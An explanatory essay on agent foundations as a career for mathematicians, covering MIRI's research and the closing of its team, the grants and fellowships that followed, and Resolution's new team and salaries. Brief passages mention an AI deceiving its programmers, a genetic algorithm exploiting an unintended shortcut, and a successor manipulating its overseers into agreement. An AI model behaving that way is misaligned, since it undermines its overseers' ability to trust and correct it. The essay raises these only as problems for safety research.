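# Agent foundations as a career for mathematicians since MIRI closed its team

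## What MIRI's agent-foundations team did and why it ended, 2013 to June 2024

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics and philosophy to work out what an agent is and how something with goals reasons, chooses, learns and modifies itself. Its researchers want to help with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. They focus on the hardest case, a superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Trial and error with such a system could be catastrophic, so they try to reason about it in advance.

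The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded much of the research in agent foundations from 2013. It turned to policy and public communication in 2023 and closed its agent-foundations team at the end of June 2024. A mathematician considering the field today has to decide whether MIRI's reasons for leaving it are also reasons not to enter it.

### What the researchers were trying to find out

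The programme took its name from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014). They argued that testing alone could never justify trust in a system smarter than its designers. They cited a genetic algorithm that, given the task of making an oscillator, turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution in a simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant. They expected a superintelligence to find stranger shortcuts, with more at stake.

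Besides tests, the team wanted a formal understanding of a system, which required a precise statement of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why that system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but stating the problem is pure theory, and work on it can begin at once. The team took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible continuations. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of it, it is hard to say what a practical chess program approximates or why its rules of thumb deserve any confidence. Agent foundations is the search for an equivalent of the game tree for agents in general.

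One strand of the work concerns logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. A reasoner given the full plan of a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes is supposed to know which chute, but a real reasoner may have no idea. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed logical induction, a theory of reasoning under this kind of uncertainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains the theory in terms of bets. The classic defence of the probability laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This test is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor, and a bookmaker who has done more computing does know more. Logical induction therefore requires only that no bookmaker can exploit the reasoner's beliefs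 *easily*, where "easily" covers both the complexity of the betting strategy and the computation behind it.

The usual advice in decision theory is to compare what would happen under each available action and take the best, but this can fail for a deterministic program, which will in fact take only one action. Suppose the program can have a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take the ten. The probability of any outcome given that it takes the ten is then 0/0, so it cannot compare the two actions. Another problem arises when a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact duplicate of itself. The two will always make the same move, but standard causal reasoning treats the duplicate's move as fixed and so recommends betrayal.

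The self-modification strand concerns how an agent could be confident that a smarter successor, or its own later self, will keep its goals. Researchers say a property "tiles" when agents that have it are not motivated to change it, so it repeats from one version to the next like tiles across a floor.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) brought all this together by contrasting two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside, seeing it only through the screen and acting on it only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. The best theory of ideal agents, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, describes an agent like Alexei. AIXI weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but it is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying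 to change and is made of the same stuff. Because she is smaller than that world, she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it. Her choice is itself a fact about the world, so she has no separate function that takes her choice as input and returns an outcome. She can also rewrite herself, for better or worse, and if she searches hard enough for solutions, she may create processes inside herself that pursue their own goals.

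Most alignment researchers now run experiments on trained models. Demski and Garrabrant compared the difference between their work and most alignment work to the difference between science and engineering. Their work starts from confusion and moves forward, while most alignment work starts from the requirements of a system and works backward. They argued that developers who build powerful systems with muddled basic concepts are in a poor position, and that ordinary AI research is unlikely to clarify those concepts along the way. They did not predict that a future AI would fail because it was bad at counterfactuals. The drawback of such a modest claim is that any one theorem is many steps from a safer machine, and researchers working on those steps get little feedback from the machines themselves.

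### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a paper of some 20,000 words for mathematicians on a difficulty that illustrates the team's work. They refined it over two workshops in 2012 and 2013.

Let T be a formal theory strong enough for arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". An agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves its goal. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule.

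1. The parent wants to prove that any action *b* the successor takes will achieve the goal. Call the claim "*b*, if taken, achieves the goal" φ.
2. The parent knows the successor's design, so it can prove that the successor takes *b* only if □φ.
3. To finish, it needs to get from □φ to φ. It needs a proof in T of the sentence □φ → φ.
4. Löb's theorem (1955) states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

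So the parent can complete step 3 only for actions that T already certifies without relying on the successor's reliability. It can approve the successor by checking its moves one at a time, but a successor whose every move the parent can work out in advance is not smarter than the parent. The parent also can't adopt □φ → φ for all φ. If it did, T would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove 0 = 1.

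The successor may have no flaw. It has the same goal and the same standard of proof as the parent, and T may be sound, but the parent cannot prove within T that T is sound.

There are ways around this problem, but each has a drawback. A parent agent that reasons in a theory stronger than T can prove that T is sound and so trust a child that uses T, but the child then needs a still weaker theory for the grandchild, and so on with every generation. Alternatively, an agent can trust its future self without a reason. Demski and Garrabrant explain that such agents tend to be consistent but will put off a task forever, since a later self can always do it. The early positive results avoided both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for "good enough" rather than the best.

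Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to take five dollars when it could have taken ten. Consider an agent that searches for proofs about its own actions, and let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the five. P is then true, because the agent gets five and the second half holds trivially when it never takes the ten. The agent can prove this, so it can prove □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Given enough time to search, it finds a proof and takes the five.

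Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked with MIRI, observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though Soares and Fallenstein warned a year later that many of the related obstacles remain in early probabilistic logics. Armstrong offered no positive result with his observation, but Demski and colleagues offered some in March 2025, after the team had left MIRI. Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. Every policy that involves self-modification behaves exactly like some policy that does not. If payoffs depend only on how a policy behaves, the two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

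The researchers were not satisfied with this proof, because an agent that settles everything in one computation is not really trusting anyone. They then considered an agent that decides one observation at a time and does not know in advance what it will later do. This required five assumptions, one of which is that the agent can estimate the value of its best later action as well as if it already knew which action that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call the results sketches and acknowledge that tiling theorems are a long way from practical advice.

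This is a fair sample of a recruit's daily work. The proofs are short and require logic and probability more than elaborate technical tools. The work goes into choosing definitions, finding an assumption that makes the theorem true, and checking whether that assumption already contains the conclusion. Beginners can contribute. The approach behind the five-assumption theorem came out of work by two MIRI interns, Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen. But someone who likes well-posed problems with an agreed standard of success may be unhappy here, because the field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not settled its basic concepts, methods or tests of success.

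### From research institute to advocate

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people who cared about the risks from AI, and made agent foundations its focus in 2013. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI responded to the objection that this work was premature if smarter-than-human AI was likely to be decades away. It argued that an aligned system needs theory that a misaligned one doesn't, and that this theory would help whether such AI came in ten years or a hundred.

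In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort again, to an engineering-heavy and mostly unpublished programme. The aim was to find practical foundations for alignable AI without using gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains today's neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether it failed because of the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

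Those two words were not a verdict on agent foundations, since the same update named two pieces of agent-foundations research as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which derive the boundary between agent and environment that older models assume. The other was Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider. Money was not the problem either. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving. But one of Soares's reasons for stopping mattered again later. He wrote that the field works to a deadline, and that research too slow to meet it is better given up.

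The agent-foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, and the public proved more willing to hear about extinction than anyone at the institute had thought. In October 2023 MIRI announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority". Its leaders disagreed about which research was promising, so the board gave separate budgets to Soares, Yudkowsky and the new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. Bourgon set out the strategy in January 2024. MIRI would work mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and research would rank third, behind policy and communications. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that human-level general AI was nine years away.

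Lisa Thiergart, the research manager, dissented in a footnote to the update. She accepted a short push on policy but thought MIRI had the greater advantage in research over the medium and long term. This only partly defended the team, because she wanted more experimental staff and more work on safety standards, and saw the agent-foundations experience as a source of theoretical frameworks for that work.

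In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI reported that the team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in the time available. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity lends a group its legal status and administration, with funds restricted to that group. They decided that parting made the most sense. MIRI praised the team's work in the newsletter but did not explain what was wrong with the alternatives.

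### The argument from time

The newsletter gives the reasoning in a sentence. Spelled out, it seems to need four premises.

1. Results in agent foundations help only if they arrive before someone builds a superintelligence.
2. At the rate of progress so far, they will not.
3. Neither more effort nor better tools would raise that rate enough.
4. MIRI has a better use for its money and attention.

Premise 3 is the one with the least behind it. An organisation that made no effort to enlarge the team in its last years of steady support did not learn much about what a larger team could do. (Whether the problems yield to effort at all is a separate doubt, and some people in the field have it.)

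Premise 2 drew the sharpest reply on LessWrong, the forum where MIRI posted the newsletter. A commenter pointed out that the benefit of a pause depends on what people do with the extra time, and asked why an institute that campaigns for one would not at least fiscally sponsor research on problems it thinks somebody must solve. Another proposed maximising the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of insight during it, a measure by which a ten-year pause with no progress is worth nothing.

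MIRI's argument that theory would come too late is weakest in the futures MIRI was working to bring about. Its estimate assumed that policy failed to buy more time, but buying time through policy was MIRI's plan. If the plan fails, MIRI expects disaster whatever the theorists do. If it succeeds, the deadline moves later and premise 2 loses its support.

Soares and Yudkowsky had an answer, because they wanted to use the pause for something else. Both held that people at their present level of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all. Humanity should first enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Anyone who believes this has little reason to pay today's mathematicians to work on tiling. But it is a strong belief, and it does not fully rebut the reply. The first commenter had anticipated this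 answer and argued that even enhanced researchers would presumably want as much prior work as possible. A reader of the January strategy update had made a related point about uploading, that if a pause may be short or fragile, the field that will use it should exist before it starts. That argument applies at least as well to agent foundations, which already had a trained team.

The other reply of 2024 disputed premise 3. One commenter had drafted an open letter against the separation, arguing that theory should be ready for a period in which AI systems do much of the research. The 2014 agenda contains a similar idea. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they saw no safe way to delegate them to machines. An AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers cannot help solve the problem of its own deceptiveness, and people can hardly ask a machine for better ways to revise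 its confidence in a claim before they have a theory of probability in which to pose the question. If that is right, people have to state the problems precisely before machines take over the research. The reply is a good reason for some people to work on the theory, but it does not show that they will finish. It also cannot provide an estimate of how long such a period would last, or an assurance that it will begin before the systems doing the research are themselves dangerous.

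Premise 4 concerns only MIRI. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, replied on LessWrong that the leadership did not have enough combined hope in agent foundations to go on supporting it, but that he considered its existence "net-positive". He added that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. All of this is compatible with thinking that a mathematician should do the work but be paid by someone else. The option of fiscal sponsorship weakens this reading, because restricted funds from outside donors would have cost MIRI little beyond administration. The commenter with the unsent letter had come to support the separation after talking to the team. The commenter now thought that researchers would be worse off inside an organisation with no hope for their work than if they could raise their own money and set their own agenda. Someone else noted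 that theorists might find it easier to get grants from people who disliked MIRI's politics.

In June 2024 all this was a hope. The team had no agreed leader or common agenda, and the most likely arrangement was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. The commenter who had asked about the pause also asked how Garrabrant and Abram Demski would support themselves. Demski was soon looking for funding. Several former members regrouped only in 2026, at a nonprofit called Resolution.

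## Independent researchers and small grants, mid-2024 to spring 2026

In August 2024 Abram Demski, a member of the team that MIRI had just closed, published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. The discussions that ended the team had taken time from his research in the first half of the year, and he had then started applying for grants and looking for a job. He set up a page on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a monthly sum, and wrote that he would much rather have money from many people who valued the work than keep justifying it to grantmakers. One commenter pointed out that even at his top tier, he would need hundreds of supporters to make a salary. Someone soon subscribed to a new $500 tier.

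People inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same work, and he expected to. He wanted his tiling work to help people decide when to trust an AI, as well as to show when an AI can trust its successor.

He did want to give up the secrecy, which had left him feeling burned out at MIRI, though he still thought that some work should stay private, mainly work that could make AI more dangerous. The idea at MIRI was that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that the lack of feedback slowed secret work down a lot, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He planned to write more in public and to open some of his research calls to anyone. This was also practical because he lived on donations, and donors need to see work to judge it.

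### Grants for people with a record

The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. In a later comment under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one of its organisers wrote that it had received only "relatively small amounts of funding" and that individuals would probably keep applying separately. The organiser hoped that a more structured organisation would appear, or that someone would join AFFINE and improve it.

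The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for a separate AFFINE project on algorithm design. The money comes from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Some of the recommendations may never become grants. One of Demski's commenters put a full researcher's pay at $10,000 a month. At that rate, the two sums would support two people for a year.

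MIRI's Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares were among the six evaluators on the fund's main panel, which recommended $43,000 for the technical research and nothing for algorithm design. The totals don't show how either of them rated AFFINE, which got two-thirds of its money from a different panel of three.

The fund recommended more money for individuals: $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, $258,000 for the theorist John Wentworth, $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor. It named MIRI as the receiving charity for half of the Eisenstat money, so MIRI was apparently still willing to let some outside research use its charitable status. An established theorist could live on grants like these, but a newcomer probably could not have competed for them.

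A newcomer could look for a job at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Vanessa Kosoy pursues what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. MIRI had singled out her infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Learning theory is the study of how close a learner with limited data and computing power can come to the best possible result. Kosoy wants a theory of agents built on that kind of guarantee. Researchers could use it to analyse precisely how an unaligned AI might cause harm, and to prove, under stated assumptions, that an alignment method works. Mathematicians trained in probability or theoretical computer science will probably find this the most familiar part of the field.

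CORAL was tiny, however. Kosoy posted a proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, seeking money to hire a third researcher. It raised nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL in 2025, a little over one salary at the commenter's rate. The *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* also offers support to researchers on this agenda, and it too depends on donations.

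Together, AFFINE, CORAL and the four individual programmes were due to receive about $1.7 million, or 5% of the round. The fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI alone.

### Dovetail and the price of a beginner

Dovetail, a research group started by Alex Altair, accepted people with no reputation. Its *Our research agenda* describes two bets. One is that mathematicians can turn many of the arguments that AI is dangerous into theorems, which would persuade more people and give more precise guidance. The other is that a system's safety depends largely on general features of its design, such as how strongly it optimises, and that mathematics is a better way to study these features than experiments on existing models.

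Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) describes in unusual detail what a small grant buys. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, gave him $60,000. He advertised in September 2024 and received 14 applications. He interviewed four people, took three, and added someone from an earlier project. He rejected some applicants because their mathematics was too weak and others because they were too advanced for him to help.

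By mid-February 2025 Altair had paid the four fellows a total of about $24,000 at $25 an hour, or about 1,000 hours of work. They had written four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. They had published no papers, because Altair did not think they had results that deserved one.

The fellows spent most of their time learning. Altair had found in his earlier project that it takes about three months to bring people up to speed, and it did again, so the fellowship ended about when research could begin. He extended it by four months. He compared the fellowship with experimental ones of the same length, where a beginner can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write a coherent paper even if the hypothesis is wrong. A failed attempt at a theorem rarely leaves much to publish. He also thought the shortfall was partly his own fault. Each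 fellow had picked a different project, so they collaborated less than they might have, and he could not keep up with the technical work of all four.

He also wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." He counted the grant and the fellows' interest as evidence in his favour but not as proof, since he had seen other people repeatedly attract both without using them well. A trained mathematician who enters the field this way may well know more mathematics than the person in charge. In its next advertisement, Dovetail allowed for that and offered to discuss whether the arrangement would make sense for both sides.

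That advertisement followed a larger grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. Dovetail (2025) offered ten-week fellowships to roughly four to six people at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year, or about £6,900 for the ten weeks. Some fellows could then stay for a year. Altair now ran the group with Alfred Harwood. They estimated that fellows would need about six weeks to get up to speed, but still expected results to take more than ten. They welcomed anyone from strong undergraduates to postdocs. Applicants had three interviews and wrote a project proposal, for which Dovetail paid them £200.

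A further call closed on 17 May 2026. The pay was the same, but applicants had to live in the UK (*Research Fellowship*, 2026). The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised the call in a bulletin, which stated that applicants needed strong ability in mathematical research but did not need experience in AI safety.

This was a publicly funded way into the field, but the contract lasted only ten weeks, with no promise of an extension, and Americans and Germans could not apply in 2026.

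### A theorem about what capable agents must know

Dovetail's scheduled talks for its winter fellows in early 2026 included an introduction to computational mechanics and a survey-like session on world models. Santiago Cifuentes had new theorems that extend a result by four researchers at Google DeepMind. Dovetail had put that result on its list of suggested projects.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an AI cannot become good at a wide range of long tasks without learning how its world works. A "world model" here is a table that gives the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* next.

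They assume that the world has finitely many states, that these probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, so δ = 0 describes a perfect agent.

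The proof works by offering the agent a choice and watching its first move. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a button in a certain room opens a door. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, both of which involve going to the room and pressing the button 20 times. One way succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, the other if it opens more than *r* times, and the agent's first move commits it to one of them. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier outcome.

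If the true probability is 0.35, a perfect agent will choose "more than *r*" for every *r* up to 6, and "at most *r*" from 7 upwards. The observer divides 7 by 20 and gets 0.35, without ever having seen the door. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome fills in the whole table. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less accurate, but the error is never more than

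√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If an agent succeeds only half as often as it could on goals 101 steps deep, its choices can still be used to estimate a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1.

Some proposals for making AI safe involve checking an AI's plans against an accurate model of the world before it acts, but people may not be able to build that model themselves. The theorem suggests that they could extract one from the AI, even if they cannot read its inner workings, and that the model becomes more accurate as the AI gets better at long tasks. Richens and his co-authors tested this in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the average error in the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

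The theorem has limits. An agent that cares only about the very next step need not contain any model. Nor does the theorem show that a capable agent *uses* its model to plan, only that its choices contain the information. Even so, it is stronger than the older result that people often cite for this idea, the good regulator theorem of 1970. As Richens and colleagues explain, the "model" in that theorem can be a policy of taking the same action in every state. (Altair had looked into paying contractors to write a proof of the 1970 theorem for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but it seemed likely to cost far more than it was worth.)

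About three months after Cifuentes joined Dovetail, his paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) dropped two of the assumptions. Its agents may choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. Without that condition, an agent could qualify by tossing a coin between the two options, which always does at least half as well as the best agent but reveals nothing.

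He also showed that much simpler goals are enough. In the example, the agent would choose between "the door opens on all of the next *r* presses" and "the door stays shut on all of the next *n*". These have probabilities P^r and (1 − P)^n, so the value of *r* at which the agent switches from one goal to the other gives P. For agents that do not randomise, the error shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the original.

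His other extension covers worlds that the agent sees only in part, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because the goals have no deadline, the agent can wander at random after its first move, and sooner or later it will have pressed the button often enough. It needs to know the odds but not where it is, and it can achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points this out himself and adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. The theorem also fails when every state looks the same if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state.

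Dovetail had asked for a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result. Cifuentes found a much smaller set, but it consists of goals that an agent can achieve by wandering blindly, and these are not obviously more plausible. His paper is still good evidence that a newcomer can prove something in this field within a few months, which Altair's first cohort had given little reason to expect. It helped that he started from existing definitions and a precise theorem with a known proof, which most problems in agent foundations lack.

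Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also extends the theorem to partly observed worlds. Goyal and Yadav assume that the observer can reset the world and put the agent through the same history again, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe. Someone drawn to this kind of theorem could therefore also work on it in mainstream machine learning, where there are more jobs and papers help people get them.

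### A month without output

By early 2026 AFFINE had become a training project, and its organisers did not want participants to produce anything. In Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), they asked for $179,520 to bring about 35 people to a chateau in the Czech countryside. They thought the problem was so hard that very likely no participant would find a clearly promising line of research. They wanted more people who understood the problem, could explain it to governments, and could start organisations once money became plentiful.

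A private funder paid for the month. The organisers also wanted up to $1.6 million to support about ten of the participants for another eleven months, and were still looking for it in February 2026. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, thought the longer programme was essential. He wrote that learning to approach the problem takes years, and that what people learned in a month might go to waste without follow-up.

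Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, doubted that the organisers knew how to make anyone good at it. In his experience, students avoid the hard problem by reading and doing coursework, because although a subject like linear algebra may be difficult, it is clear what to do next. Mateusz Bagiński, who led the project, replied that people need to know which approaches have already failed, and why, before they try their own. Mayer's worry applies especially to mathematicians, who are good at coursework and used to being rewarded for it.

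Thirty people attended, from 28 April to 28 May. The mentors included Demski, Kosoy and Richard Ngo. Each week had four days of planned talks and workshops and two days of sessions run by participants. There were too few mentors, so the organisers built an app where participants could offer to explain topics to one another. At first, participants didn't believe that nobody would judge them on output, and they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through, the organisers paused the programme to tell everyone that they were spending far too much effort on presentable work.

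A month after the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. The scores are decent evidence that participants enjoyed the seminar and thought they had learned a lot. But the participants had chosen to spend a month on this subject, there was no comparison group, and one month is too soon to judge a long-term effect. The organisers admitted that they could not measure whether participants had learned to think more freely about the problem, which was what they cared about most.

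Afterwards they went back to Manifund to ask for two months' pay at the minimum wage, so that three of them could plan a second seminar for January. They still hoped to run the longer fellowship.

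## Larger employers and more money, from mid-2026

In the summer of 2026, while AFFINE was appealing for money to cover minimum-wage pay, a new nonprofit called Resolution raised $160 million. It had launched in June as Sequent, but the founders then learned that a friend had started a formal-verification company with that name about a month before the launch. They announced the new name two weeks after launching, in *We're changing our name*.

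### A large organisation for theorists

After MIRI closed its team, most of the groups that might employ a theorist in agent foundations had only a few members. Resolution planned to be larger, with 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, a large office in Berkeley, and researchers in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. It had nearly 30 staff by August 2026, according to *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. An AI-written listing from July on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board gives a target of more than 60 within six months.

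The founders came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Timaeus, a nonprofit that has since merged with Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau worked at the institute, where the alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme. Irving was the institute's chief scientist and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work there on singular learning theory, which uses the geometry of a neural network's best settings to explain what the network learns. Many different settings can compute the same function, so the best ones form a shape with corners and crossings, where standard statistical theory fails.

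Resolution wants reasons to trust a superintelligence before anyone trains it. One such reason would be a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour as rare as required, given enough training time and data. The founders do not expect to prove this for real neural networks. They hope to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can.

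One example is debate, a method Irving has worked on, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. Game theorists might prove that the debaters are in equilibrium only when they behave safely, but the proof is useless if training never reaches the equilibrium, and learning theory is needed to determine whether it does. The founders' main scientific argument for putting so many theorists in one place is that researchers in separate organisations swap such problems too slowly, perhaps once every six months. They also argue that a large organisation can raise money more easily and afford the security that AI companies may require before sharing their best models.

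Much of this work will suit a mathematician better than agent foundations would, because it has stated assumptions, theorems and experiments to check them against. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* described a Resolution project to encode some of Heisuke Hironaka's work in Lean. Hironaka is best known for his theorem on the resolution of singularities, which singular learning theory relies on.

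Resolution has a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors report to Irving but have substantial autonomy over research, hiring and team culture. At MIRI, the agent-foundations team depended on two sponsors, Soares and Yudkowsky, and ended when they lost hope in the work. A director at Resolution has more protection from a sceptical colleague, though Irving and the funder could still decide that a research area was not worth its cost.

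### The agent-foundations team

Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he would work at Resolution with Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They intend to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. Demski has an employer again, two years after he was looking for patrons at $500 a month.

Gillen lists three current projects. The first builds on a theory called condensation, which treats concepts roughly as a filing system. A mind sorts what it knows so that it needs to open only a few files to answer a question. If two minds that file the same information well must end up with similar files, people have some hope of finding their own concepts inside an AI. Otherwise, the AI may have nothing that corresponds to an instruction such as "don't harm anyone".

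The second project, on trust and legitimacy, continues Demski's work on tiling. An agent that relies on others needs a way to tell a legitimate change of mind from manipulation, because a successor does not earn its overseers' trust just by talking them into agreeing with it.

The third project is to find better foundations for game theory. The standard theory fails when a program plays against a copy of itself or when programs can read one another's code. Future AI systems may often be in these situations.

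Gillen writes that this work is "unlikely to be very useful if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is developed soon", and he thinks the same of most AI safety work. He considers delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical research. MIRI's leaders believed something close to this when they closed the old team, but unlike them, he thinks the research is still worth some people's time.

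His view fits poorly with the rest of Resolution, whose founders built it on the assumption that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. They wrote in their launch announcement that agendas like agent foundations have long-term goals but contain deep ideas that researchers might apply to existing language models much sooner. It can be reasonable for the organisation to hope for useful by-products and the team to hope for more time, but they may then favour different projects. A recruit should ask who would decide if Resolution wanted a quick application and the team wanted another year on definitions.

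The team had reservations about joining. Gillen worried that Resolution's work on automating research might make AI generally more capable and so leave less time. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of the abilities that models already have. Still, he wrote that joining is not a moral or technical endorsement of everything else at Resolution. He added that Resolution plans to publish some of its discussions of the subject. He joined partly to find out whether AI could speed up the team's own research, and was unsure how much it would help.

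MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky, remains unconvinced by the larger project. He opened a 90-minute debate with Irving in August 2026 by saying that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them (gustaf (2026), *Transcript*, published in November). Irving signalled strong disagreement. A mathematician who sides with Yudkowsky can still find the team's problems interesting, but would not expect them to be solved in time because of a bigger budget.

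### Openings and pay

The team plans to hire experienced researchers first, and interns and junior researchers later. Gillen gave no date for the second stage.

The pay is very high for the field. Salaries in Berkeley start at $236,000 in Resolution's September 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. The second of five levels pays $346,000, and the top level pays $930,000. Someone who can lead a large and ill-defined area of research would likely get $451,000. The lowest salary is about double the $10,000 a month that a commenter had suggested for Demski in 2024. Research engineers in Berkeley are on the same scale, but remote engineers at the first four levels earn about 40% less, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. The agent-foundations team may use a different scale, though it would be hard to justify a separate scale for theorists of the same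 seniority.

The philosophy posts are worth considering for someone who likes the conceptual side of agent foundations. The programme will study what it means for a model to have a concept such as honesty, and whether people should hand conceptual research over to models at all. Applicants can qualify with a PhD in a subject such as mathematics or with a record of rigorous research. They don't need experience in alignment if they can explain why they want to change field. Resolution can sponsor visas, and it pays applicants for a timed work test. It gave preference to people who applied by 28 September but set no final deadline.

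Theorists can also apply to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). ARC looks for explanations of what neural networks compute that are precise enough to reason from. In 2025 it was mainly recruiting visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team had joined that way. The bar was significantly higher for people who wanted a permanent post straight away. RESI is a nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields. They want to define AI safety exactly and then build something that provably meets the definition, as cryptographers did with secrecy. That aim is narrower than a theory of agents, but it needs the same skill at choosing definitions.

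### Iliad's courses and fellowships

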